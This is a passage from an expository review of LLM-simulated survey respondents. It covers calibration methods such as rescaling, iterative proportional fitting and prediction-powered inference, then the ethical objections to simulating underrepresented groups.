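| New African countries, new questions | 0.126 | 0.082 | 0.080 |

In the first row, the model had been trained on answers to the same questions from 46 other countries, and naming the right African country clearly helped. In the last row, naming the right country reduced the error by only 0.002. Fine-tuning still improved the predictions a lot, but almost none of the improvement was specific to the country. For an unsurveyed population and a new question, this model's prediction was little more than a generic answer. Cao and colleagues also found that all their models' predictions varied less between countries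 than the human answers did.

A test that used the same questions and countries in training and evaluation would not have revealed this. Holding out only countries would have revealed little of it, because the first row looks good. Researchers need to hold out whatever will be new when they use the simulator. If both the question and the group will be new, they need to hold out both together.

Training on individual answers can improve accuracy while making the simulated population less varied. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) fine-tuned Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on World Values Survey answers from 12 countries. The method, direct preference optimization, trains a model to prefer one answer to another rather than to match the share of people who gave each answer. On six held-out questions, accuracy rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, and the Wasserstein distance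 fell from 0.69 to 0.55. But the standard deviation of the simulated answers fell from 64% to 50% of the human figure.

For Nigeria, the simulation kept only 11% of the spread in human answers, compared with 70% to 87% for the rich Western countries in the study. The accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds, because always giving each country's most common answer would have scored 63.2%, though that rule used the test answers. Ziaei had the model give its most likely answer each time, but drawing answers at a temperature of 1 changed only 3.7% of them and barely increased the spread, because training had made the probabilities themselves too concentrated.

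### Rescaling the output

A researcher who can't retrain a model can still adjust the share it assigns to each answer. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* fits a regression that predicts the human share for an option from the model's share, then rescales the results to sum to one. In its example, the model's shares for trusting doctors and nurses "a lot", "some", "not much" and "not at all" are 60%, 20%, 20% and 0%, while the human shares are 25%, 50%, 10% and 15%. The regression would lower very high shares and raise very low ones. But because its only input is the model's share, it has to give "some" and "not much" the same corrected share, although the human shares are 50% and 10%.

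The regression improved the match in 94.8% of the combinations of dataset, model and method, by an average of 16.3 points on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. Most of the gain came from methods that had scored badly before the adjustment. Across five leading models without personas, the average score rose from 64 to 85 when the researchers counted sampled answers, and from 80 to 85 when the model stated percentages. Between one and ten human distributions were often enough to fit the regression.

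Some of these gains may have little to do with the model's knowledge. On the World Values Survey, nine of the 15 combinations of model and method ended with the same score, 80.3. A regression that ignored its input would give every option an equal share, so 80.3 is probably the score for equal shares. The test set was also small, with roughly a tenth of the 92 questions. Because the same regression adjusted every group, scores rose for some groups and fell for others. The average score for stated percentages rose from 80.6 to 89.4 for Western Africa and fell from 86.2 to 84.1 for Northern Europe.

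When the human shares for the same question are available, a transport map can match them exactly. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* uses a monotone map, which moves answers up or down an ordered scale without letting them cross. Suppose the simulated shares for "disagree", "neutral" and "agree" are 10%, 20% and 70%, and the human shares are 25%, 25% and 50%. The lowest 25% of simulated answers should become "disagree". That takes all of the original "disagree" answers and three quarters of the "neutral" ones. Continuing up the scale gives this map:

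| Simulated answer | Becomes "disagree" | Becomes "neutral" | Becomes "agree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagree (10%) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Neutral (20%) | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Agree (70%) | 0% | 28.6% | 71.4% |
| Result | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The researcher applies the same map to every persona. If the simulated shares in one group are 0%, 10% and 90%, the map turns them into 7.5%, 28.2% and 64.3%. These may not be the group's real shares, because the map is based only on the whole population. A separate map for each group would fix that, but would require human answers from each group.

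Rescaling can also correct the spread alone. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) spreads out answers that are too similar but keeps their average the same, so any error in the average remains.

### Fitting complete questionnaires

Rescaling does little to correct the correlations between answers to different questions. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* simulated an American survey with two open models. Their answers on unrelated issues were 1.73 and 2.80 times as strongly correlated as real people's. After the researchers adjusted the share of each answer to match the survey on every question, the ratios were still 1.54 and 2.43.

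Huang and colleagues combine their single-question model, which better predicted the share of people giving each answer, with their sequential model, which better captured the links between answers. The sequential model generates 16 complete questionnaires for each simulated person. An algorithm called iterative proportional fitting then adjusts the weight of each questionnaire, without changing any answers, until the shares match the single-question model's predictions.

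In this example with two yes-or-no questions, the single-question model predicts 60% yes on question 1 and 50% on question 2:

| Answers | Generated questionnaires | After fitting question 1 | Final weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 30% | 45.0% | 43.9% |
| Yes to question 1 only | 10% | 15.0% | 16.1% |
| Yes to question 2 only | 10% | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| No to both | 50% | 33.3% | 33.9% |

Only 40% of the generated questionnaires have a yes answer to question 1, so the algorithm multiplies their weights by 60/40 and the others by 40/60. The weighted share of yes answers to question 2 is then 51.7%, so the algorithm corrects that share in the same way, which slightly changes the share for question 1. It alternates between the two questions until both shares match their targets. The odds ratio, which measures the link between the answers, stays at (30 × 50)/(10 × 10) = 15 throughout.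 Among all distributions with the required shares, the result has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the generated questionnaires.

The next table shows one model's results on the European Social Survey for countries left out of training. The first two columns use Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the last gives the error in Cronbach's alpha, the measure of consistency. Lower is better in every column.

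| Method | Single questions | Combinations of answers | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question at a time | 0.014 | 0.039 | 0.493 |
| Questions in sequence | 0.045 | 0.049 | 0.089 |
| Fitted questionnaires | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.028 |

Fitting removed the trade-off in this test. The improvement was smaller when the themes of the questions were also new. The error for combinations of answers then rose from 0.009 to 0.045, which was still the lowest of the three methods. In a test with only 1,000 training respondents, fitting still helped with the links, but the error on single questions was 0.054. Fitting also passes on any error in its target shares, and it cannot restore a combination of answers that the sequential model never generated. Missing combinations are a particular risk for people whose views are unusual for their group.

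The method needs complete questionnaires from real people. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* removes this requirement for new surveys by giving each simulated person random but lasting traits, such as little interest in politics or a more conservative view of climate policy than others in their party. When the researchers also matched the shares within each party, the correlation between unrelated issues fell to 1.10 times the human level with one of the open models.

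Raising the temperature also lowers the correlations, but partly by making each simulated person's answers unstable. When real people answered twice, ten days apart, 8.1% of their answers moved to the other side of the scale. For simulated people, the figure was 15% to 18% with a higher temperature, instructions to be diverse, or invented life stories, and 7.4% with the lasting traits. The traits worked less well in GPT-6.1 Sol, where a plain instruction to hold mixed views matched the human correlations better once party shares were fitted.

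### Six simulators with one small pilot

Most projects have much less human data than these training sets contain. In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a simulator using pilot data from 74 people, 5% of the 1,466 respondents to a South Korean survey. The respondents rated 18 true and 18 false claims about COVID-19 on a four-point scale. Each person's discernment score is their average rating of the true claims minus their average rating of the false ones.

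Choi's team simulated the other 1,392 people from their traits and attitudes. Two simulators had no access to the pilot, two had five of its respondents in the prompt, and two were versions of Qwen3 8B fine-tuned on all of it. The prompted models rated the claims either all at once or one at a time. One fine-tuned version wrote out its answers, and the other had an added component that chose among the fixed options. The team also tested rectification, which corrects estimates without changing the simulated answers.

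It scored three kinds of match. The structural score compares how discernment correlates with 12 traits in the real and simulated data, and is 1 only if the correlations agree in both direction and size. The marginal score is the Wasserstein distance between the real and simulated distributions of discernment. The individual score is the correlation between each person's real and simulated discernment.

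| Simulator | Structural (higher is better) | Marginal (lower is better) | Individual (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pilot, all claims at once | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| No pilot, one claim at a time | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Five examples, all claims at once | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Five examples, one claim at a time | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuned, written answers | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
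| Fine-tuned, fixed options | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

When the prompt covered all the claims at once, adding five examples cut the marginal error from 0.72 to 0.23, but the structural score didn't improve and the individual score stayed low. When the prompt covered one claim at a time, the examples again improved the distribution but lowered the structural score from 0.80 to 0.61. Someone who checked only the distribution would have chosen the examples both times, and in the second case would have got a worse account of which people believe false claims.

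Fine-tuning with fixed options scored best in all three columns, but its lead was clear only on the marginal score. On the other two, its confidence intervals overlap those of the simulator that rated one claim at a time without the pilot. Choi's team used one pilot and one training run per method, and the two fine-tuned versions differ so much that another run could plausibly change the order.

The paper doesn't report how well the pilot data alone would have matched the population. If discernment scores are roughly normally distributed, the individual errors imply a standard deviation of no more than about 0.8 points. The scores of 74 random people would then typically be about 0.1 points from the population's distribution, closer than any of the simulators. To estimate only the distribution, the researchers would probably have done better to use the pilot directly. A simulator might still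 help predict particular people's discernment, but even the best one explained only about 14% of the variation.

The best simulator also worked unevenly across groups. Its structural score was 0.85 overall, 0.69 for people aged 55 to 69, and 0.40 for conservatives (interval 0.00 to 0.65). Choi and colleagues treat the gap for conservatives as suggestive because the group is small. They could detect it only because they had real answers from 215 conservatives outside the pilot. A researcher with only the pilot data would have had about 11 conservatives, too few to notice the problem.

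## Correcting estimates with human answers

A researcher who only needs an estimate, such as the share of people who support a policy, can measure the simulator's average error on some real people and subtract it from the simulated estimate. The simulator itself doesn't have to be accurate. The best-known form of this correction, or rectification, is named after *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023).

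### Subtracting the average error

The method needs a large pool of *N* profiles, for example from a census, with people's traits but not their answers. It also needs a random sample of *n* real people who have answered the question. The simulator answers for everyone in both sets. Write *Y* for a human answer and *f* for a simulated one, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The corrected estimate is

(average of *f* over the pool) + (average of *Y* − *f* over the real people).

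Suppose the simulated answers average 0.56 over 10,000 profiles. For 200 real people, the human answers average 0.40 and the simulated answers for the same people average 0.55. The simulator is 0.15 too high for these people, so the corrected estimate is 0.56 − 0.15 = 0.41.

The result is slightly above the human average of 0.40 because the simulator gives 0.56 for the pool but 0.55 for the sample. This difference suggests that the sample happens to contain slightly too few people who are likely to say yes, and the formula corrects for that.

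Over many random samples, the first part of the formula averages E(*f*) and the second averages E(*Y*) − E(*f*), so their sum averages E(*Y*), the true share, however bad the simulator is. If the simulator's output were always yes, it would contribute 1 to the first part and −1 to the second, leaving the average of the human answers.

This argument holds only if the pool and the sample represent the same population and the same simulator is used for both. Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that an error measured on one version of a model may not apply to the next. The researcher also can't measure the error using answers that went into the simulator's training or prompt, because the simulator will probably look more accurate on those people than on others.

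As the title of Mozer's paper suggests, the formula is identical to the difference estimator that survey statisticians have had since the 1970s. The main change is the source of the predictions.

### When the correction adds noise

Removing the bias can make an estimate less precise. If the pool and the sample are independent, the variance of the corrected estimate is

Var(*f*)/*N* + Var(*Y* − *f*)/*n*,

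compared with Var(*Y*)/*n* for the human answers alone. With a large pool the first term is negligible, so the correction helps only if the differences between human and simulated answers vary less than the human answers do. Write *ρ* for the correlation between the two across individuals, and *σ* for a standard deviation. The condition is then

*ρ* > *σ*(*f*) / 2*σ*(*Y*).

If simulated answers are as spread out as human ones, the correlation between the two has to exceed 0.5. The better of Suchecki and Florès's two simulators reached 0.28.

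In two cases in the original paper, the correction did worse than the human-labelled data alone. In a study of deforestation, a weak prediction model raised the number of labelled points needed to reject a hypothesis from 35 to 40. In a study of proteins, the number rose from 652 to 869 when the researchers cut the pool to 1,000.

The remedy for weak predictions is to trust them less. *PPI++* (2023) multiplies the simulated answers by a weight *λ*, which gives

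(average of *Y*) + *λ* × (average of *f* over the pool − average of *f* over the real people).

With a weight of 0, the estimate uses only the human answers, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. With a large pool, the best weight is Cov(*Y*, *f*)/Var(*f*), the slope of a regression of human answers on simulated ones. The estimate's variance is then 1 − *ρ*² times what it would be with human answers alone, so *n* people give the same precision as *n*/(1 − *ρ*²) people would without the simulator. The table shows how many people would be needed without the simulator to match the precision of 200 people after each kind of correction, assuming a very large pool and equal variance in human and simulated answers.

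| Correlation | Full weight | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 111 | 202 |
| 0.3 | 143 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 333 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 1,053 |

If the correlation in the earlier example were 0.5, the best weight would be about 0.5 and the estimate would be 0.405. The weight also compensates for simulated answers that vary too little or too much. Giving each profile its average answer is a fault in a simulated population, but it helps here because drawing answers at random would add noise and lower the correlation.

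### Small gains in real surveys

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of this approach for simulated surveys in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*. They used two American panel surveys. One supplied the average daily energy intake of about 8,500 people, and the other, Pew's panel, supplied a question about living standards and one about the Supreme Court. They simulated the answers with four fairly small models and used answers from 100 real people to correct the estimates. The table averages the results over the three questions. Bias is the error in the estimated average as a percentage of the true average, and the last column shows the increase in the effective size of the human sample.

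| Simulator | Bias, simulation alone | Bias, tuned correction | Gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic prompt | 55.6% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Personas from earlier answers | 50.8% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| Fine-tuned on earlier waves | 34.7% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Fine-tuned on other surveys | 86.2% | 3.5% | 1.3% |

According to the abstract, the bias was 24% to 86% with simulation alone and below 5% after rectification. However, the 24% came from a baseline that used no language model, and the persona method's bias was still slightly above 5% after rectification. With full weight instead of tuned weights, the bias was still 7% to 19%, and the 100 people gave an effective sample size of only 57 to 68.

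The tuned weights averaged about 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the corrected estimates were close to plain averages of the 100 human answers. The largest gain in effective sample size was 14%, for diet with personas, which narrows a confidence interval by about 6%. The models are old and stronger ones should do better, but the table of correlations shows how much they would have to improve.

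Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, also found small gains in a broader test. They estimated 83 averages from two large American surveys, one on opinions and one on health, using a pool of over three million census-survey records. Conventional statistical models trained on survey answers increased the effective sample size by 7% to 12% on average, while the best language models increased it by less than 3%. Gains for regression coefficients were usually smaller.

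Language models did have an advantage for questions with little training data. On self-rated health, GPT-5-mini's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.44, about as well as those of a statistical model trained on 1,000 respondents. So a language model may be the better choice for a new question, at least until enough people have answered it to train a statistical model.

A researcher with a fixed number of human answers can use some to fine-tune the simulator and the rest to correct its estimates, a step called rectification. Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 answers to the diet question in several ways. Bias was lowest when 20% went to fine-tuning and 80% to rectification. Putting more into fine-tuning raised the measured efficiency gain, but also the bias and the uncertainty. They recommend reserving most of the answers for rectification, unless the aim is a simulator for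 follow-up questions, which a corrected average can't answer.

The variance formula suggests why it is hard to improve the estimate by fine-tuning on some of the human answers. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 before fine-tuning. Using 200 of the 1,000 answers for fine-tuning leaves 800 for the correction, and the correlation must rise to about 0.52 just to keep the variance the same. Using 800 for fine-tuning would require a correlation of 0.90. Cross-fitting reduces this trade-off. The researcher trains the predictor on part of the sample, predicts the answers of the rest, and rotates the parts until every person has a prediction from a model that was not trained on their answer.

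### Informal checks and statistical correction

Many studies leave a model's estimates uncorrected because its answers matched human answers in a related setting. Hullman and colleagues contrast this "validate-then-simulate" approach with statistical calibration, in which researchers use human answers to the question being studied to correct the estimate.

Drawing on econometric work by Ludwig and others, they set out two conditions that must hold for uncorrected answers to be safe. The model must not have trained on the study's scenarios or on others to which the researcher wants to generalise. Its errors must also cancel out in the quantity being estimated, whether that is an average or a difference between groups.

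A high rate of correct answers doesn't guarantee this second condition. In a simulation that Hullman and colleagues cite, predicted labels were right 90% of the time, yet a regression that used them was off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Establishing that the errors are harmless takes the human answers that the simulation was supposed to replace, so someone who already knew this would have little need for a simulation.

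Learning a better prediction from human data does not provide the missing guarantee either. In *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, Jiang and Liu (2026) trained a separate model to predict the human answer from several simulated ones. This cut the error by up to 58% for population averages and 71% for individuals. But they aim for accurate predictions, and distinguish this from methods that provide valid confidence intervals for an estimate.

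Statistical correction has limits too. It removes bias on average over repeated samples, so any single corrected estimate can still be wrong. It also requires enough human answers to measure the error well, and Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher who has those answers would be just as happy using them alone. Given the gains so far, the answer will often be yes. In one study they describe, adding 100,000 simulated decisions in moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones made the estimates at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions would have. That gain could justify the extra work in an expensive health study, but probably not in a routine poll.

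### Thirty members of a small group

A correction that is valid for a whole population can be wrong for every group in it. In the earlier example, the simulator's estimates were 10 points too high for group A and 40 points too low for group B, but its average error was zero, so an overall correction would leave both groups' errors unchanged.

Mozer proves that adding more human answers doesn't solve this problem. A pooled correction shifts the estimates for two groups equally, so the error in the gap between them stays the same, whatever the sample size. The proof concerns the two arms of an experiment, but the algebra is the same for men and women or for two ethnic groups. In Krsteski and colleagues' diet data, an overall correction reduced the error for six of the seven groups they examined but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. Such a correction offers little protection to a small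 minority, since it can increase the error even for half the population.

Measuring the error separately in each group solves this, but it requires answers from real members of each group. Suppose a survey includes 30 members of a minority, and simulated and real answers within the group correlate at 0.5. The best tuned correction makes the estimate as precise as a survey of 30/(1 − 0.5²) = 40 members. For an opinion on which the group is evenly divided, the margin of error falls from about 18 points to 15.5. With a correlation of 0.28, the estimate would be only as precise as a survey of fewer than 33 members. A 5-point margin would require a correlation of 0.96.

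No simulator is likely to reach that, because people are not consistent enough in their answers. Suppose people asked an evenly split yes-or-no question twice give the same answer 80% of the time, and the inconsistency is random. Even if a simulator predicted each person's exact chance of saying yes, its predictions would correlate with their answers at only about 0.77, which would make 30 people's answers as informative as 75 people's. The correction multiplies the effective sample size, so it adds least when the sample is smallest. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* instead measures a simulator as equivalent to a fixed number of respondents.

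Even 40 is a best case, because the researcher must estimate the weight from the same 30 people. *No Free Lunch* (2025) analyses a version in which the researcher chooses the weight using one half of the sample and applies it to the other. As a rule of thumb, this improves on the human answers alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n*/2 − 2). The threshold is 0.10 for 200 people, 0.28 for 30 and 0.58 for 10.

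Choosing the weight and measuring the error on the same people makes the errors look smaller than they are. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, found that this made confidence intervals too narrow in their small samples of about 20 to 40 labels. They used full weight for their human data instead. For a survey group with a correlation of 0.5 and equally spread answers, full weight would gain nothing.

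Researchers can instead take the weight from other groups or an earlier survey. A poor weight makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the correction still comes from the group's own members.

### Borrowing from other groups

Applying a correction from some groups to another is riskier. If the simulator's estimates are 12 points too high for most groups, a researcher might subtract 12 points for a group with few or no respondents. This assumes that the simulator's error in that group is the same as elsewhere, or follows a pattern visible in the other groups. If the actual error differs from the assumed one, the corrected estimate will be off by the difference.

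Borrowing a correction from other groups can still give a more accurate estimate. In the example of 30 people, the group's own corrected estimate has a standard error of about 8 points. A precisely known correction from other groups would usually do better if the simulator's error in this group were within about 8 points of its error in the others. But 30 people are too few to check this, because their answers measure the simulator's error in the group only to within about 18 points either way.

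Emmenegger and colleagues propose a more cautious form of borrowing. They use other groups or questions to learn how predicted answers relate to human ones, adjust the predictions, and then measure the remaining error on members of the target group. If the borrowed relationship is wrong, the estimate loses precision but remains valid in large samples. They also prove that, with the best weight, a borrowed rule that only shifts or rescales the predictions does not improve the estimate, so borrowing can help only if the relationship is curved.

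Survey statisticians have long used data from other groups to improve their estimate for a given group, without any simulator. In partial pooling, a model estimates each group's answer partly from its own members and partly from the pattern across groups, and relies more on the pattern when the group is small. *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (Kim, 2026) compared this method with simulated samples in a preregistered test on a Korean media survey. Both were used to estimate the use of services such as YouTube in 14 groups defined by sex and age. With 100 real respondents in total, partial pooling was as accurate as averaging each group's answers would be with about 384.

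Kim also removed each group in turn from the human sample to see how well the methods would estimate a group with no respondents. The method that started from the simulated share and updated it with the group's own answers had no answers to use, so its error stayed at 14.4 points whether there were 50 or 800 respondents in the other groups. The error for partial pooling fell from 11.1 to 4.6 points over the same range.

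With 50 respondents, correcting the simulated shares by an error pattern learned from the other groups gave an error of 9.5 points. This was lower on average than the error from partial pooling, but not consistently enough to meet the preregistered standard, and the clearest sign of an advantage disappeared against a stronger version of partial pooling. With 400 or more respondents, partial pooling was clearly more accurate.

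Simulated answers did help as another predictor in the partial-pooling model. Adding Gemini's answers reduced the error for missing groups by 2.75 points with 50 respondents and by 0.93 points with 800. Kim added this analysis after the main test and it covers one survey, so it needs repeating. This is still the most promising use of a simulator for small groups in this literature, because the weight given to the simulated pattern is estimated from the human data.

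The study's teenagers show how the assumption behind borrowing can fail unnoticed. The persona collection included nobody under 19, so every simulated "teen" was 19, while the survey's teenagers were 10 to 19. A correction learned from adults can't make up for the missing ages. The simulated figures differed by 7.5 points from those of real 19-year-olds and by 12.9 points from those of younger teenagers.

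Confidence intervals may not reveal such errors. Partial pooling's 95% intervals contained the full survey's figure 86% of the time with 50 respondents and 82% with 800. More data narrowed the intervals but didn't remove the error caused by the model's assumptions.

### When the human sample misses people

Rectification treats the human sample as the truth. Wei and Zhu state that it does not by itself correct the bias that arises when people refuse to answer or the survey can't reach them. Suppose 40% of a minority don't speak the survey's language well enough to take part. Support for a policy is 50% among those who can take part and 20% among those who can't, so the true figure is 38%. A simulator gives 55% for everyone. This is 5 points too high for the people the survey reached, so the corrected estimate is 50%. Surveying more people from the reachable part of the group would leave it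 at 50%.

A better simulator could help. If it gave 55% for the people who speak the language and 25% for the others, its average over the whole group would be 43%, and subtracting 5 points would give exactly 38%. But this works only if the profiles record language and the simulator's error is the same for the people the survey missed as for those it reached. We cannot check the second condition from the survey, because it has no answers from the people it missed.

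Hou and Wang show how to combine weighting, the usual alternative, with a simulator so that the estimate is unbiased if either the simulated averages or the estimated chances of taking part are right. The method also requires that some people of every relevant kind take part, and that participants answer as similar nonparticipants would.

When the assumption is in doubt, Hou and Wang suggest asking how far it could be wrong and reporting the resulting range. If the simulator's error among the missing 40% could differ by up to 20 points from its error among the rest, the estimate for the group could be off by 8 points in either direction, in addition to its sampling error.

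## Simulated people in place of underrepresented groups

Critics object to simulating members of minority groups for two reasons, which they often conflate. One is that the answers are inaccurate and lead to bad decisions. The other is that replacing people wrongs them even when the answers are accurate. Better models and more human data could in principle resolve the first objection, but not the second.

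The first objection is already well supported. Simulators misportray some groups, and a researcher can't measure or correct those errors without answers from the group's members. For now, that is reason enough not to base an important decision about a small group on simulated answers alone. The second objection will matter more as simulators improve, because if it is right, no amount of accuracy would justify some uses.

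### Practical obstacles and intrinsic ones

*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 proposals for replacing human participants with language models. Thirteen were papers or technical reports and three were commercial products. Ten favoured replacement, five were mixed and one was critical. Fourteen mentioned speed or scale as a motive, eight lower costs, eight more diverse data, and six protecting participants from harm. Argyle and colleagues' GPT-3 study is among the ten in favour, with diversity as its motive.

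The review separates practical obstacles from intrinsic ones. The practical obstacles are that models invent facts, retain the attitudes of the period their training data comes from, represent minority opinions poorly, and can't supply measurements such as reaction times. Agnew and colleagues accept that better technology may overcome all of these. They also say these obstacles don't weaken the case for protecting people from harm. The intrinsic obstacles are conflicts with the values of representation, inclusion and understanding.

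This account of representation and inclusion starts from Sherry Arnstein's 1969 essay on citizen participation, in which she argues that real participation gives power to people who lack it. Representation means acting on people's interests and responding when their views change. Inclusion means giving them some control over the process. A participant can withhold an answer, leave, complain, or report an unethical study to a regulator or a newspaper. Nobody has to deal with a complaint written by a model. When developers replace participants with models, the developers take over some of these powers, and others disappear.

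The argument about understanding is weaker. A researcher interprets someone's answer partly by imagining being in that person's place. Agnew and colleagues imagine an alien that appears in a laboratory, nudges the mouse and registers a 2 on a seven-point scale of preference between two websites. The researcher has no grounds for counting this as a preference. Agnew and colleagues accept that a language model is less foreign than the alien, since it learned from human text, but think that researchers can imagine being in its place only to a very limited degree.

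This seems to me to be a problem of accuracy. If the alien's clicks had matched people's preferences in thousands of tests, the researcher could use them as evidence about people, as a doctor uses a thermometer. The researcher would still lack people's own accounts of why they preferred one design, which is a serious loss in an interview study but a small one in a poll with five fixed options.

### The second objection, premise by premise

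The claim that replacement wrongs people even when it is accurate can be put as an argument:

1. On some matters, members of a group have knowledge or standing that outsiders lack, because of their position in society.
2. When others decide such matters, members have a claim to speak for themselves and to influence the decision.
3. A simulated respondent can't exercise that claim for them, because they didn't appoint it and can't correct or dismiss it.
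4. So replacing them with simulated respondents denies them something they are owed, however accurate the answers are.

The first premise comes from standpoint theory, which holds that what people are well placed to know depends on their social position, and that marginalised people often notice things others miss. Wang and colleagues use this idea to rank uses of simulation. They consider it worse to replace people with simulations when asking what it is like to be a woman in America, where social position determines what counts as a true answer, than when asking about immigration policy, where it only has a bearing on the answer.

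If we assume perfect accuracy, though, the first premise adds little support to the objection, because an accurate simulation would reproduce whatever the members know. The objection then has to rest mainly on the second and third premises. Standpoint theory still helps to explain why accuracy is hard to achieve and who is qualified to judge it.

In her 1991 essay *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, the philosopher Linda Alcoff argues that a speaker's position affects how listeners understand and value their words, and that privileged people who speak for less privileged ones often reinforce the inequality between them. One of her examples is Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote first-person accounts of the lives of Indigenous women. A group of Indigenous writers asked her to "move over" because her work was disempowering for Indigenous authors. Their complaint would hold even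 if her books contained no mistakes. A persona prompt can likewise produce thousands of first-person accounts in an afternoon, none of them written by a member of the group.

Wang and colleagues give examples of others speaking for disabled people. Relatives and carers have often pressed for medical treatment of autism, while autistic people's preference for accommodation and less stigma went unheard. Researchers have also blindfolded sighted people instead of recruiting blind ones. These examples involve errors as well as exclusion, so they support both objections.

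Miranda Fricker's 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice* describes a related wrong, which is done to someone in their capacity as a knower. A jury that disbelieves a witness out of racial prejudice does this, and so can an official who never thinks to ask people what they know. Fricker also uses a distinction between an informant, who chooses what to tell us, and a mere source of information, such as the rings of a tree. A simulated sample draws on people as sources of information, so those who could have been informants have lost the chance to choose what to tell us, even if every simulated answer is right.

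When someone speaks for others, Alcoff asks whether the speaker is accountable and what effect the speech will have. She doesn't conclude that people should speak only for themselves, since that would leave some groups with nobody to speak for them. The second premise also can't hold for every decision, since a company doesn't owe blind customers a say in the scent of a shampoo, and a poll of 1,000 people doesn't wrong the millions it leaves out. The claim is most convincing when a decision seriously affects a group whose members would otherwise have had some influence on it.

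### Nineteen researchers interview a model

In *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) had 19 qualitative researchers in the United States try interviewing a language model in place of human participants. Each brought a transcript from a recent interview study, described a participant to GPT-4 Turbo, and interviewed the simulated participant. Many were surprised by how closely the answers resembled what real people had told them, and they raised most of their objections after asking several more questions.

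Some of these objections concerned errors. One researcher simulated a student admitted to an elite university without giving any demographic details, and the model described someone with plenty of resources and strong family support. When she made the student a low-income Latina whose parents had not been to university, the answers focused on what the student's community lacked. Another researcher had assumed that ride-hailing apps gave drivers very little information. Some real drivers told her they had all the information they needed, but the model went along with whatever her questions implied. A third had interviewed occupational therapists, who first said that they tried not to separate people with dementia from other residents, then admitted days later that they often had to. He thought a model would give only the first, official answer.

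The interviewees were worried about erasure, in which plausible simulated views replace a community's own. A more accurate model would reduce that risk, but it would not settle their concerns about consent and might make them worse. One researcher recalled a gig worker who clearly knew more about a sensitive subject than he wanted to say. A model prompted to play him may answer anyway. Unless it also reproduced his reticence, a model that accurately captured what he knows would reveal what he had chosen to keep private.

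The researchers were also uneasy about how much control they had over the simulated participants. "You get to dictate who you're talking to," one of them said. Recruiting real people brings in participants the researcher didn't expect, whereas a persona contains only what someone thought to put in it. Researchers can also reword a prompt until the answers fit their expectations. Publishing the prompts in advance and keeping every run would help with that, but the simulation would still leave out people the researchers hadn't thought to describe.

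The study is limited because it used one model, now old, without fine-tuning. The volunteers were mostly academics with a professional interest in defending interviews, and William Agnew worked on both papers, so the papers aren't fully independent. More importantly, Kapania and colleagues interviewed researchers, not the drivers, immigrants and disabled people those researchers study. Some of the researchers share a background with the people they study, but the study doesn't show how many members of these communities would object to being simulated. Kapania and colleagues endorse the disability movement's principle of "nothing about us without us", which is a good reason to ask community members whether they object.

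### When nobody would have asked

The best reply to these objections is that without simulation there is often no data on these groups. A national poll of 1,000 people will include about two members of a group that makes up 0.2% of the population, too few to report a figure for the group. Officials then rely on their own impressions. A rough simulated estimate could be better than that, and Wang and colleagues accept that some researchers may reasonably use simulations when a human study would cost too much.

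But the groups that are expensive to survey may also be the ones that models simulate worst. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) describes this as likely. It was written by a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), with members from organizations including Gallup, Pew and the US Census Bureau. The task force did not measure this, but its expectation fits the low scores for countries with little text and few surveys. The reply therefore works better as an argument for using simulation to decide whom to recruit. If simulated answers suggest that deaf parents may have an unusual problem with a school's booking system, the school has a reason to find some and ask them. A cheap estimate could still make the real survey seem unnecessary.

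Another reply is that some questions distress people. Asking refugees or survivors of discrimination about their experiences can harm them, and the proposals that Agnew and colleagues reviewed include experiments on what to say to someone who is suicidal. Testing bad messages on people at risk would plainly be wrong, but if a harmful message passes a simulation, the error harms the people who later receive it. Researchers can therefore reasonably use simulation to rule out messages before a trial, but not to show that the remaining ones are safe. One of Kapania and colleagues' interviewees suggested working with community members to learn how to hold such conversations. Another thought simulation was more defensible for hate groups, whose members she didn't feel safe interviewing.

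Pilot studies are the easiest case for using simulated people. Rothschild and colleagues describe having simulated respondents complete a questionnaire repeatedly to find ambiguous wording or questions that don't produce useful answers. In a community of 60 people, every pilot uses up some of the time and goodwill of potential participants in the main study, so testing the questionnaire on a model first seems considerate. One interviewee in Kapania and colleagues' study warned that even a simulated pilot can fix a researcher's attention on the wrong topics, but interviews with real people can correct that.

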